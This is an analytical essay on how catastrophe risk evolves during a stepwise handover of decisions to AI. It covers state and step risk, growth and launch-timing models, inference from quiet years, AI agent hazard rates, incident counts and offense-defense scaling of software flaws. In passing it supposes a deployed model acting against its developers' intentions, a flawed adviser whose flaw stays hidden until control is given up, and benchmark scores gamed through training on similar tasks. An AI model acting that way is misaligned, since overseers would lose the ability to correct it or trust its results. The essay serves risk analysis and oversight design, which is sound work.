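# Does the risk of catastrophe rise or fall while work is handed over to AI step by step?

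## Risk that grows with time and risk that comes with each step

One argument against handing decisions over to AI slowly is that every extra year adds the same risk of catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control of the future away from it. A longer handover would then be more dangerous than a short one. The argument treats the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet, as constant.

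It also assumes that danger builds up over time, which is true of only some dangers. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A large asteroid, for example, is more likely to strike before 2040 than before 2030 because there are ten more years in which it can happen. Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, comes from making a particular change and ends when the change is complete. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and concludes that spreading the same gains in AI capability over more months adds state risk but doesn't change step risk.

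The two kinds of risk are easier to define than to tell apart. A standing nuclear arsenal is the standard example of a state risk, because each year brings a chance of a false alarm or a runaway crisis, however many quiet years came before. But building the arsenal also carried a step risk, as does replacing its command system.

A first training run seems to carry step risk, and the resulting model adds state risk once it is in service, because it has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions or fall into the wrong hands. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats the training of a stronger model as dangerous in itself, however fast or slowly the frontier moves. Many step risks together can also resemble state risk. If twenty companies each make their own first run at some point in a decade, an outside observer sees something close to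 a steady yearly risk, although all of it comes from the individual runs. Halting new runs would end that risk, whereas halting the production of new warheads does nothing about the existing ones.

A permanent AI adviser, one that a government consults on every major decision and can no longer do without, is even harder to classify. Adopting it is a step. If the only danger is that its goals were flawed from the first day, the total risk has a ceiling. A 20% chance of a flawed adviser stays 20% whether it serves for five years or fifty, though the damage may come late. If its makers update it every year, each update is a new step. If attackers can tamper with it on any day, it carries a state risk with no ceiling. A workable test for state risk is whether another year of the same arrangement, with nothing new built or switched on, adds to the total risk. Another year of partial delegation,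 the stage at which AI does much of the work and people keep some of the decisions, probably does, though the amount may change from year to year.

### One handover under five hazard curves

Suppose that people could complete a handoff today, giving AI decisions they could no longer reverse, at a step risk of 20%. If they took ten years instead, they would understand the final step better, and its risk would fall to 5%. During those years they would delegate only partially, at a hazard rate that starts at 2% a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The example also assumes that a successful handoff ends the danger, which would be false if someone could tamper with the AI adviser.

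The chance of avoiding catastrophe through both the decade and the final step is 0.95 × e^(−H), where H is the yearly hazard added up over the ten years (the cumulative hazard). The total risk is 1 minus this chance.

| Hazard rate during the handover | Hazard at year ten | Cumulative hazard H | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2% a year | 2% | 0.200 | 22.2% |
| Halves every two years | 0.06% | 0.056 | 10.2% |
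| Doubles every three years | 20.2% | 0.786 | 56.7% |
| Short hump: doubles to 4% by year three, then halves every two years | 0.35% | 0.192 | 21.6% |
| Long hump: doubles every three years to 8% at year six, then halves every two years | 2% | 0.433 | 38.4% |

The slow route is safer than an immediate handoff, which carries a 20% risk, only if H stays below 0.172, an average of about 1.7% a year. With a constant hazard it is slightly riskier, but a hazard that fell by just over 3% a year would make it safer. A low hazard at the end isn't enough, as the short hump shows. Its hazard at year ten is about a sixth of what it was at the start, yet the slow route is still slightly riskier than handing off at once, because the comparison depends on the area under the curve, and most of that area lies in the early years.

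### Passing through danger faster

The best-developed case for haste comes from economic theory. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a hazard rate, δ(A), that is always above zero and depends only on the level of technology, A. A given level may contain threats, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as early detection of new diseases; δ is the net result. If X is the area under the hazard curve over all future time, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard falls toward zero fast enough to keep X finite.

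The central move is a change of variable. As long as technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level exactly once, so one can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of technological development and 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. If the speed doubles over some range of levels, the world spends half as long there and runs half the risk, even if each new level is more dangerous than the last. People living through the acceleration would see the hazard rise faster and might reasonably be alarmed, but the world would have had to cross those levels anyway. If X is infinite, catastrophe comes sooner or later at any speed. Stopping permanently at a level with a positive hazard makes X infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that returning to the technology of 1924 would not help either, because the world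 would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

In the running example, suppose the short hump in the hazard depends on the stage of delegation rather than the date, and people pass through the stages in five years instead of ten. Cumulative hazard halves to 0.096. Total risk falls from 21.6% to 13.7%, provided that the final 5% step risk also depends only on the stage reached. If the step risk instead depends on years of safety work, and five years lower it only from 20% to 10%, total risk is 18.2%, which is still below 21.6% but by a much smaller margin.

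*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the argument, includes the objection that if risk is low now and the peak ahead is high enough, speeding towards it may not be worthwhile. On the model's own terms this fails, because a higher peak makes time spent near it more dangerous and so makes haste more valuable. The objection succeeds if the world can wait while risk is still low and do something useful in that time. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, halting for a century carries a cumulative risk of about 9.5%. That is a small risk to accept if the century produces protection that flattens the peak, but there is no benefit in accepting it if the century produces nothing.

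So far the argument gives no reason to expect the hazard ever to fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit as much. Their second model supplies one. Society can consume at most A, and chooses a fraction x of that; it gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by forgoing risky ways of producing things. The hazard is then

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard, and sacrifice lowers it. A planner who discounts the future chooses x to maximize expected welfare. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, x stays at 1, and the hazard rises with growth. Once they are richer, another unit of consumption is worth little and the future they stand to lose is worth more, so they begin to buy safety and the hazard turns down. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve. The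 fall is quick enough to leave a chance of permanent survival only if a parameter γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, exceeds 1.

This curve plays out over centuries, so it is only loosely relevant to a ten-year handover of work to AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation starts in 1949, and the hazard reaches 0.1% a year about now and begins to fall around 2049. The chance of survival from today is roughly 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points to it. Their formulas imply that the hazard eventually declines by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

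"Faster is safer" holds only if the acceleration moves everything forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which the hazard is the product of a dangerous technology that grows as (1 + t)^k and a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2) regardless of the technology's pace. Cumulative risk is finite for any k below 1. When k is one half, it equals 2, which leaves a 13.5% chance of survival. If only the dangerous technology speeds up, so that k rises above 1, cumulative risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain.

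A handover to AI could easily resemble this counterexample. Companies and ministries can delegate more decisions within months, but inspection regimes, courts and vaccine factories don't automatically speed up with them. AI may speed up some of those too, which would make the acceleration more balanced, but that has to be shown for each field and can't be derived from the integral.

### When speed is itself a danger

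Step risk weakens the case for haste. To represent it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of development. After the change of variable, the risk at each level is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is below 1, faster development lowers that risk. If ζ is exactly 1, speed has no effect, a case they liken to the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technology, in which a faster pace brings the same number of trigger pulls closer together. If ζ is above 1, faster development adds risk, for instance because several untested changes interact or because one team of inspectors has to watch them all at once.

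Suppose the running example takes twenty years instead of ten, with the final step held at 5%. If the 2% yearly hazard is pure state risk (ζ = 0), total risk rises from 22.2% to 36.3%. If the hazard is proportional to speed, total risk stays at 22.2%. If the hazard grows with the square of speed, halving the pace cuts the yearly hazard to a quarter, and total risk falls to 14.0%. Slowing down therefore lowers the risk only if the yearly hazard falls by a larger factor than the number of years grows.

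A mixture of these kinds of risk is more plausible than any one of them alone. If half of the 2% is state risk and the other half grows with the square of speed, a ten-year handover has the lowest total risk, at 22.2%. The total rises to 26.0% if the handover takes either five or twenty years.

The latest version of the theory has moved toward this picture. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate which minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below that rate, growth involves no trade-off between consumption and safety. According to a passage from the new version, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, step risk can make the safest growth rate finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero. 2PM takes this as proof that one should outrun risk and never wait for it to pass,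 but the passage supports less than that, because a civilization can overshoot a finite optimum and the theory doesn't establish whether the world is now growing faster or slower than that.

Sensible policy widens the conditions under which acceleration lowers risk. In the 2024 version, once society has started to pay for safety, a brief acceleration can lower risk even with ζ somewhat above 1. This is because society takes more precautions when the danger per year is greater, and one precaution, such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens, can cover several experiments at once. Protective equipment lacks this advantage because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy is optimal throughout, but they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy on such risks is far from optimal.

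Most models built specifically for AI set ζ to 1 by assumption. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the hazard is h(F) + k(F)Ḟ, where F is the capability of the most advanced models, Ḟ is its rate of growth, h is the danger of having those models in service, and k is the danger per unit of capability gained. The baseline puts the probability of catastrophe during an unrestrained AI takeoff at 75%, with state and step hazard contributing equally. This is a conditional scenario, not an estimate. If the takeoff runs at half the speed and safety knowledge at each capability level stays the same, the total state hazard doubles while the total step hazard is unchanged, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 87.5%. But in the same calibration, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. Applying that factor to the whole takeoff lowers the 75% to 39%,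 before counting the hazard of the extra year itself. Whether delay helps or harms therefore depends less on the split between state and step risk than on what people accomplish during the delay.

### Whether there is a safe far side

All the claims about humps assume that the hazard eventually falls. The idea that humanity is going through a short period of unusual danger, with safety afterwards, is usually called the "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good grounds for it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that its supporters have mostly asserted it without strong defense. *Summary*, a forum digest of one of Thorstad's papers, reports his criticism of an earlier growth model that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. Thorstad regards that model as the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of existential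 risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands this doubt, and they seem to be right on the specific point, because technology now raises the hazard directly and wealth only pays for protection. But the same doubt applies to the condition β > α, which means that a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety could always push the hazard down. They reply that if the condition fails, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption shrinks to nothing, so the speed of growth cannot affect survival. That is a reason to plan for worlds where safety can be bought, but it isn't evidence that ours is one of them. The condition would fail, for example, if a pathogen were cheap to make and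 very expensive to defend against.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers the bleaker case, in which transformative AI runs the economy but does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version of the model, the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. In another, the hazard levels off above zero. If growth continues without end, the total hazard over time is infinite in both cases, and extinction is certain however fast the economy grows. Slower growth only postpones the high hazard, though the extra time is worth something to the people who live in it.

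Thorstad's doubt counts against both the slow and the fast handover. If the world is no safer after the handover, the slow route exposes people to risk for a long time without making them safer at the end. The fast route is worse in one respect, because people take a 20% step risk up front and end up no safer than before.

### How quickly safety has to improve

The example so far assumes that the ten-year handover cuts the final step risk from 20% to 5%. Timing models focus on that improvement. The simplest is Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as trading accumulating state risk against a one-off risk at launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch rises proportionally faster than the background hazard reduces the chance of surviving to attempt it. If the launch risk p falls at a constant proportional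 rate r and the background hazard is a constant h, the best time to launch is when p has fallen to h / (h + r).

If the step risk falls from 20% to 5% in ten years, it shrinks by about 13% a year. With a constant 2% annual hazard, the formula gives the best time to hand off as about 3.3 years, when the step risk has fallen to 12.6% and the total risk is 18.2%. So a slow handover can beat an immediate one even when the hazard is constant. The ten-year version does worse than an immediate handover because ten years is too long.

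If the hazard doubles every three years, the best wait shrinks to about 1.4 years, for a total risk of 19.2%. If it halves every two years, waiting longer keeps lowering the total risk indefinitely. With the short hump, where the hazard rises and then falls, waiting 1.4 years is good and waiting six is worst, at 22.3%. The total drops below 19.2% again only after some twenty years. Anyone who has already waited through the rise should therefore keep waiting while the hazard falls.

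The formula implies, uncomfortably, that a government that puts the chance of its own destruction at 5% a year, and cares only about avoiding it, would accept a step risk of up to 26.5%. It would therefore hand off at once.

Bostrom uses similar mathematics to answer a different question. He considers only people now alive and counts their ordinary deaths as the harm of waiting. The background hazard is 2.5% a year, corresponding to 40 remaining years of life, and a successful superintelligence would cut it to 1 in 1,400. For the step risk in the running example, his formula gives a wait of about 2.2 years. This is close to Binder's 3.3, but only by a coincidence of inputs. Bostrom's 2.5% mostly represents individual deaths from age and disease rather than catastrophes that kill a large share of humanity, so his delays are not suitable for someone concerned only with humanity's long-run survival.

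In his results, the best time to launch depends heavily on the pace of safety work. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under his formula is to launch immediately, because waiting barely reduces the risk. At about 26% a year, the best delay is 3.3 years. At about 86%, it falls to 1.4 years because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense only when safety work moves at an intermediate pace and the initial risk is high.

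Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety progress is steady. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its precursors, and he expects moderate progress. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities for safety work. He therefore assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate and then a long slow tail. On this schedule, the best policy is often to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Likewise, in the running example, if the first year of a handover cut the step risk from 20% to 10%, a handoff after that year would carry a total risk of 11.8% at the constant 2% hazard, about half that of the full decade.

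The burst of progress in safety research is a conjecture, and so is a matching rise in danger. Bostrom thinks that if background mortality changes sharply when AGI comes within reach, it will more likely rise than fall, through new bioweapons, drone swarms or a major war, and that this is a reason to keep the pause short. Waiting may therefore be most dangerous in the same period when safety research is most productive.

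How fast safety work reduces risk is very uncertain. The running example implies that risk halves every five years. Gan's scenario, fitted to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways of pacing AI development, implies that it halves every 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research. Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. He asks how productive it must be for a regulator to promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Doing safety research first and then resuming development at the old pace requires a productivity within 21% of the minimum that any policy would need. At that productivity, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% if development continues at full speed.

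### Adopting slowly in order to learn

Time can make a system safer, and it can also let people learn how dangerous the system was all along. Bostrom separates these two effects in a further model. The decision-maker does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. A fixed launch date is no longer optimal. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures, but this policy is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

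In the running example, the 20% can be read as a one-in-five chance that the AI system has a fatal flaw. If each year of partial delegation has a 50% chance of exposing an existing flaw, the chance that the system has one falls to 11.1% after a year without finding one and 5.9% after two. If people call off the handoff whenever they find the flaw, a two-year trial at the 2% hazard leaves a total risk of about 8.7%. This is far less than the risk of an immediate handoff, even with no improvement in the system. The trial doesn't reduce the risk if the flaw stays hidden during routine work and appears only after people have given up control.

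Economists disagree about how learning should affect the speed of adoption. As Gan summarizes their papers, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about a technology's risks over time, while Gans (2025) finds that learning from adoption itself generally favors faster adoption. The answer depends mainly on where the knowledge comes from. A society that holds back loses little information if knowledge comes with time, through research and watching others, but it learns little about how AI fails if that knowledge comes from use.

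People learn from using AI, which is a reason to give it more of the work early where they still check the results and can take the work back. But this is a poor reason to bring forward the handoff itself, because once the handoff is irreversible, nobody can act on what they learn. In Gan's summary, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show that when it is unclear how society will learn about the danger, a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee. For a handover, that would mean basing each further transfer of decisions on what people learned from the previous one, without fixing the total number of years in advance.

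## What years without a catastrophe can show

If people are to base each transfer of decisions to AI on what they learned from the last one, they need a way to tell whether the hazard has risen or fallen. The most obvious evidence is that no AI catastrophe has happened so far. That is weak evidence about the size of the hazard and, on its own, almost no evidence about whether it is rising or falling.

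At a constant hazard rate of h a year, the chance of T years without a catastrophe is e^(−hT). This chance drops to 5% when hT is about 3, so T quiet years rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year. Four quiet years are compatible with a hazard rate of 75% a year, at which the odds of getting through any single year are slightly worse than even. Twenty quiet years are compatible with a rate of 15% a year. Ruling out the 2% a year of the running example would take 150 quiet years.

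Drug regulators know this bound as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. The 75% is therefore the highest risk the record does not exclude, not an estimate of the risk. A drug company can lower the limit by enrolling more patients. If 1,500 patients have no event, the limit falls to 1 in 500. There is only one world to observe, so the limit on the risk of catastrophe falls only as years pass without one.

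In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for 200,000 years to show that the chance of natural extinction in any given year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They add that this survival gives no similar guarantee about risks our ancestors didn't face.

Even a very long record without a catastrophe can leave open a small risk that would still matter a great deal, though it rules out a high one. Physicists once argued that a new particle collider was safe because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions were almost sure to produce a catastrophe, the Moon's chance of surviving would be around e^(−10,000). But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that, on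 the same physicists' most cautious calculation, a catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000 would still give the Moon a 37% chance of surviving.

When the hazard changes over time, the bound applies only to its average. For example, over ten years one hazard might stay at 2% a year, another might rise from 0.5% to 5.1%, and a third might fall from 7.2% to 0.2%. The area under each curve is 0.2, so each gives an 82% chance of a decade without a catastrophe. Such a decade is therefore not evidence for any of them over the others, even though the rising hazard ends at more than twenty times the falling one.

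### A falling estimate of an unchanged hazard

Suppose the hazard of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year, so the expected hazard is 5.05%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% at the lower hazard and 37% at the higher one. After such a decade, the probability of the higher hazard falls from 50% to 27%, and the expected hazard falls to about 2.8%. This estimate falls because the observer has learned something, while the actual hazard stays the same (Ord 2023, *The Lindy Effect*).

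The estimate can fall while the hazard rises. If the hazard in both worlds grows by 5% a year, it is about 65% higher after a decade, yet the expected hazard after ten quiet years is 3.7%, well below the original 5.05%. Ord proves more generally that if the hazard grows as any fixed power of time, and its scale is unknown and could be arbitrarily close to zero, an observer's estimate still eventually falls as the quiet years add up. Only faster growth, such as exponential growth, changes this result.

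This matters for the argument against a slow handover, because compounding an expected yearly risk overstates the danger of a long wait. Over fifty years, a yearly risk known to be 5.05% gives a 92% chance of catastrophe, while the two-worlds mixture gives 52%. But the lower figure isn't evidence that waiting makes anything safer, because in the dangerous world the risk is the same in the fiftieth year as in the first.

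### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such events occur. Suppose a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors typically find eruptions in only one period out of eleven, so they underestimate the rate by a factor of 5.5.

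Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but rejects the conclusion. If eruptions were that common, a long line of survivors would be extremely unlikely, so the length of the record is evidence that eruptions are rare. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian can obviously treat Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk, and a person on Earth who knows the same facts should conclude the same.

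In the forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened on Thomas's paper, Trammell considers two equally likely hazards, 50% and 10% per period. Surviving one period lowers the probability of the higher hazard to 36%, just as a period without rain would if the event were rain. Lukas Finnveden replies that with two planets, one theory of how to reason about one's own place among observers gives 38.5%, though he doubts that any sizeable effect is real.

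Thomas seems to be right, but the dispute covers only part of the problem anyway. An event that kills a large share of humanity, or takes control of the future away from it, can leave many people alive to observe it. With loss of control, the bigger worry is that they might not notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper in medicine, recommends that when a study finds zero events, readers check how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If an AI adviser has a fatal flaw and can already no longer be withdrawn, the years before the flaw shows will look uneventful.

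### When failures are plentiful

AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, have failed thousands of times in tests. Yet researchers still can't tell whether an agent's chance of failing at the next step rises or falls as a task goes on.

METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, gives agents tasks and records how long people need for the same work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results fit well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

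Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that is below 1 if the hazard falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. His estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. But METR's own curve fits slightly better, and the two curves' estimates of the longest task an agent can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of twenty.

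The decline may be another case of the two-worlds effect, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder per minute than others, most successes on long tasks are on the easier kind, so the average hazard seems to fall. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither a Weibull curve nor a curve of METR's type can rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely the curve is measured.

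Zhao gets around this by using repeated runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so two one-hour runs are riskier than one two-hour run. If the hazard rises, they are safer. In METR's records of tens of thousands of runs, Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the runs suggest a rising hazard. In the newer release, this result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people.

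Even the firmer result has two possible explanations. Errors may compound as an agent works, or tasks that take people longer may be disproportionately harder for AI. METR's data can't distinguish between these because they don't contain the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents meant for production use, also reports an accelerating hazard, with collapse after as few as sixteen self-directed steps. Constant, falling and rising hazards all have some support, even in a field where failures are common and easy to repeat. A trend in the risk of catastrophe would be harder to establish, because nobody can rerun a decade of history to see how often it ends badly.

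### Near misses, incidents, capabilities and forecasts

Since catastrophes can't supply the data, people use more frequent events as substitutes. The hazard can be written as the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that one of them becomes a catastrophe. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar split between how often a system fails and how often a failure does harm, and requires measuring the two separately. Most substitutes track only the first factor, so people who rely on them are assuming that the second stays the same.

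Near misses are the closest substitute. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) lists false alarms and accidents caused by computer malfunctions, power failures and faulty intelligence, and concludes that the risk of accidental nuclear war can't be zero. That conclusion is sound, but a trend in near misses is harder to interpret. If near misses fall from ten a year to five while the chance that one turns into a catastrophe rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from about 1% to about 5%. A handover to AI could have this effect, because it removes people who might stop a failure. The same essay says that if a computer had replaced one man in such a crisis, it would have followed protocol, and war might have resulted. A rising count is also ambiguous, because people may simply have started to report near misses they used to hide. Aviation has a mature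 system for confidential reports, but *Quantifying Automation Risk* finds less standardized practice in medical AI and content moderation.

Smaller incidents are more numerous, but using them to estimate the risk of catastrophe assumes a stable ratio of small accidents to very large ones. That assumption can fail badly, as it did in nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analyzed 174 accidents since 1946 and found that the rate of costly accidents per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. The falling rate was still a poor guide to the worst case, since the 2011 Fukushima accident alone caused nearly 60% of all the damage in the record.

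Counts of AI incidents also miss much of what happens. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident reaches a public database only if someone can detect the harm, recognizes AI as the cause, keeps a record and reports it, and if the database picks up the report and counts it as within scope. Databases usually capture sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers but miss slow, diffuse harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing biases. Public attention inflates the count, but growing familiarity with AI makes each incident less newsworthy. The proposal suggests that underreporting is the stronger bias. Counts of exploited software flaws avoid some of these problems, but using them to judge the risk of catastrophe also requires assuming that small attacks and catastrophic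 ones rise and fall together.

Interpreting incident counts also requires knowing how much AI is used. If people use AI ten times as much and each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, the yearly number of incidents grows fivefold even though the systems have improved. An insurer pricing a single use would care about the risk per use, but the hazard rate depends on the yearly number of incidents.

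Capabilities can be measured before incidents occur, but they are more indirect evidence about catastrophe. A higher score leads to catastrophe only if someone, or the AI itself, can then do something dangerous, tries to, and gets past the defenses. It is also uncertain whether a higher score raises or lowers the hazard. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A model with a longer horizon makes fewer mistakes in delegated work, which would lower the hazard, but it can also help with longer attacks, which would raise it. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), warns that many readers overstate its precision and that it doesn't show how long AI can work independently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at a 95% success rate, although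 rare failures matter most once nobody checks the work. When a score depends on few tasks, developers can also raise it by training on similar ones, as *How to game the METR plot* argues for cybersecurity contests.

Expert forecasts can in principle take all of this into account. They depend on experts knowing something about the hazard that the record doesn't show, and forecasters of unprecedented events get almost no feedback on whether they do. Forecasts are also easy to misread. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* criticizes turning a yearly forecast into a risk for the whole century as if the yearly figure were a known constant. With inputs its author considers realistic, that method gives a 76% chance of nuclear war within 100 years, whereas a model that revises its estimate after each peaceful year gives 57%. For the same reason, a forecast may fall from 5% to 3% over a decade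 only because no catastrophe occurred in that time. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by giving their reasons or by answering conditional questions, such as how the risk of an epidemic would change if AI acquired a particular laboratory skill.

### Evidence that should change minds

An observation is informative to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. In the example, a quiet year is only about 1.1 times as likely in the safe world as in the dangerous one. A test result three times as likely in the safe world would shift the odds as much as eleven quiet years. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates recommends looking for questions that separate low-risk from high-risk worlds early. Bates thinks it is better to ask whether AI alignment will turn out to be easy than when AI will arrive.

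Showing whether the hazard is rising or falling requires comparing two dates, and the share of failures detected has to be either constant or known. One way to estimate that share is to plant faults and see how many the monitors find. If monitors find 40 real failures in a year when they catch 80% of the planted ones, the true number is probably about 50. If they find 30 the next year but catch only 40% of the planted ones, the true number is probably about 75, so failures probably rose even though the monitors found fewer.

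The evidence also has to cover both factors of the hazard. Suppose that testers attack the same kinds of hospitals, laboratories and power grids every year, using the best AI tools then available to real attackers, and succeed less and less often. This would be evidence that the risk is falling, provided that real attempts aren't multiplying faster than the success rate drops. If attempts triple while the success rate halves, successful attacks still increase by half. Rising success in the same tests would be evidence that the risk is rising. So would the removal of human checks from systems that fail as often as before, even if no incident has followed yet.

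## Who gains when attackers and defenders both get better tools

When both sides of such a test use AI, the attackers' success rate depends on whose work the tools improve more. The offense-defense balance is the usual term for how easy it is to attack relative to how easy it is to defend. It varies with the kind of attack, what the attacker wants and who the two sides are. A tool that protects a bank against thieves may do little for a small hospital that a foreign intelligence service is targeting.

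Political scientists often express the balance as a ratio of costs. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this assumes the same ratio at every level of spending. They instead use a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. One can then keep the two investments equal and see how the attacker's expected success changes as both grow.

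Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half of its border. The wall is nearly useless, because invaders go around it. If both sides double their budgets, the wall covers the whole border and the defender is much better off, although the ratio of spending hasn't changed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and software attacks, growing investment on both sides likewise favors attack at first and defense later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Investment can mean capability as well as money, so an AI tool that lets everyone find software flaws twice as fast has the same effect as doubling both budgets.

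### A program with ten flaws

Their software model counts zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are measured in expected discoveries, and neither side can find more than N. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A) flaws. The defender finds and fixes min(N, D), which leaves a share (N − min(N, D))/N unfixed. If the two searches are unrelated, the same share of the attacker's finds is still usable:

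Expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

Suppose there are 10 flaws (N = 10) and both sides make the same effort x. At x = 2, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender has missed 80% of all flaws, so the attacker holds 1.6 zero days on average. The number rises to 2.5 at x = 5, falls back to 1.6 at x = 8 and reaches zero at x = 10. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, most of those the attacker finds are already useless. If the defender makes twice the attacker's effort, the peak halves to 1.25, but it still comes when the defender has found half the flaws.

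This hump resembles those in the hazard curves above, but it depends on capability instead of time. If both sides' capabilities advance together, faster progress means less time near the peak. Whether the curve falls after the peak depends on the model's assumptions, including that defenders fix everything they find.

### Finding flaws without fixing them

Garfinkel and Dafoe don't vary the repair rate, but their formula is easy to extend. If the defender fixes only a fraction f of what it finds, the attacker holds x(N − fx)/N zero days at equal effort, for x up to N. With ten flaws, simple arithmetic gives:

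| Share of found flaws fixed | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 8 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The curve peaks at x = N/(2f), which is below N only if f is more than one half. If f is one half or less, better tools keep helping the attacker until both sides know every flaw. Even if f is higher, N(1 − f) flaws remain open once both sides know them all, and further searching doesn't close them.

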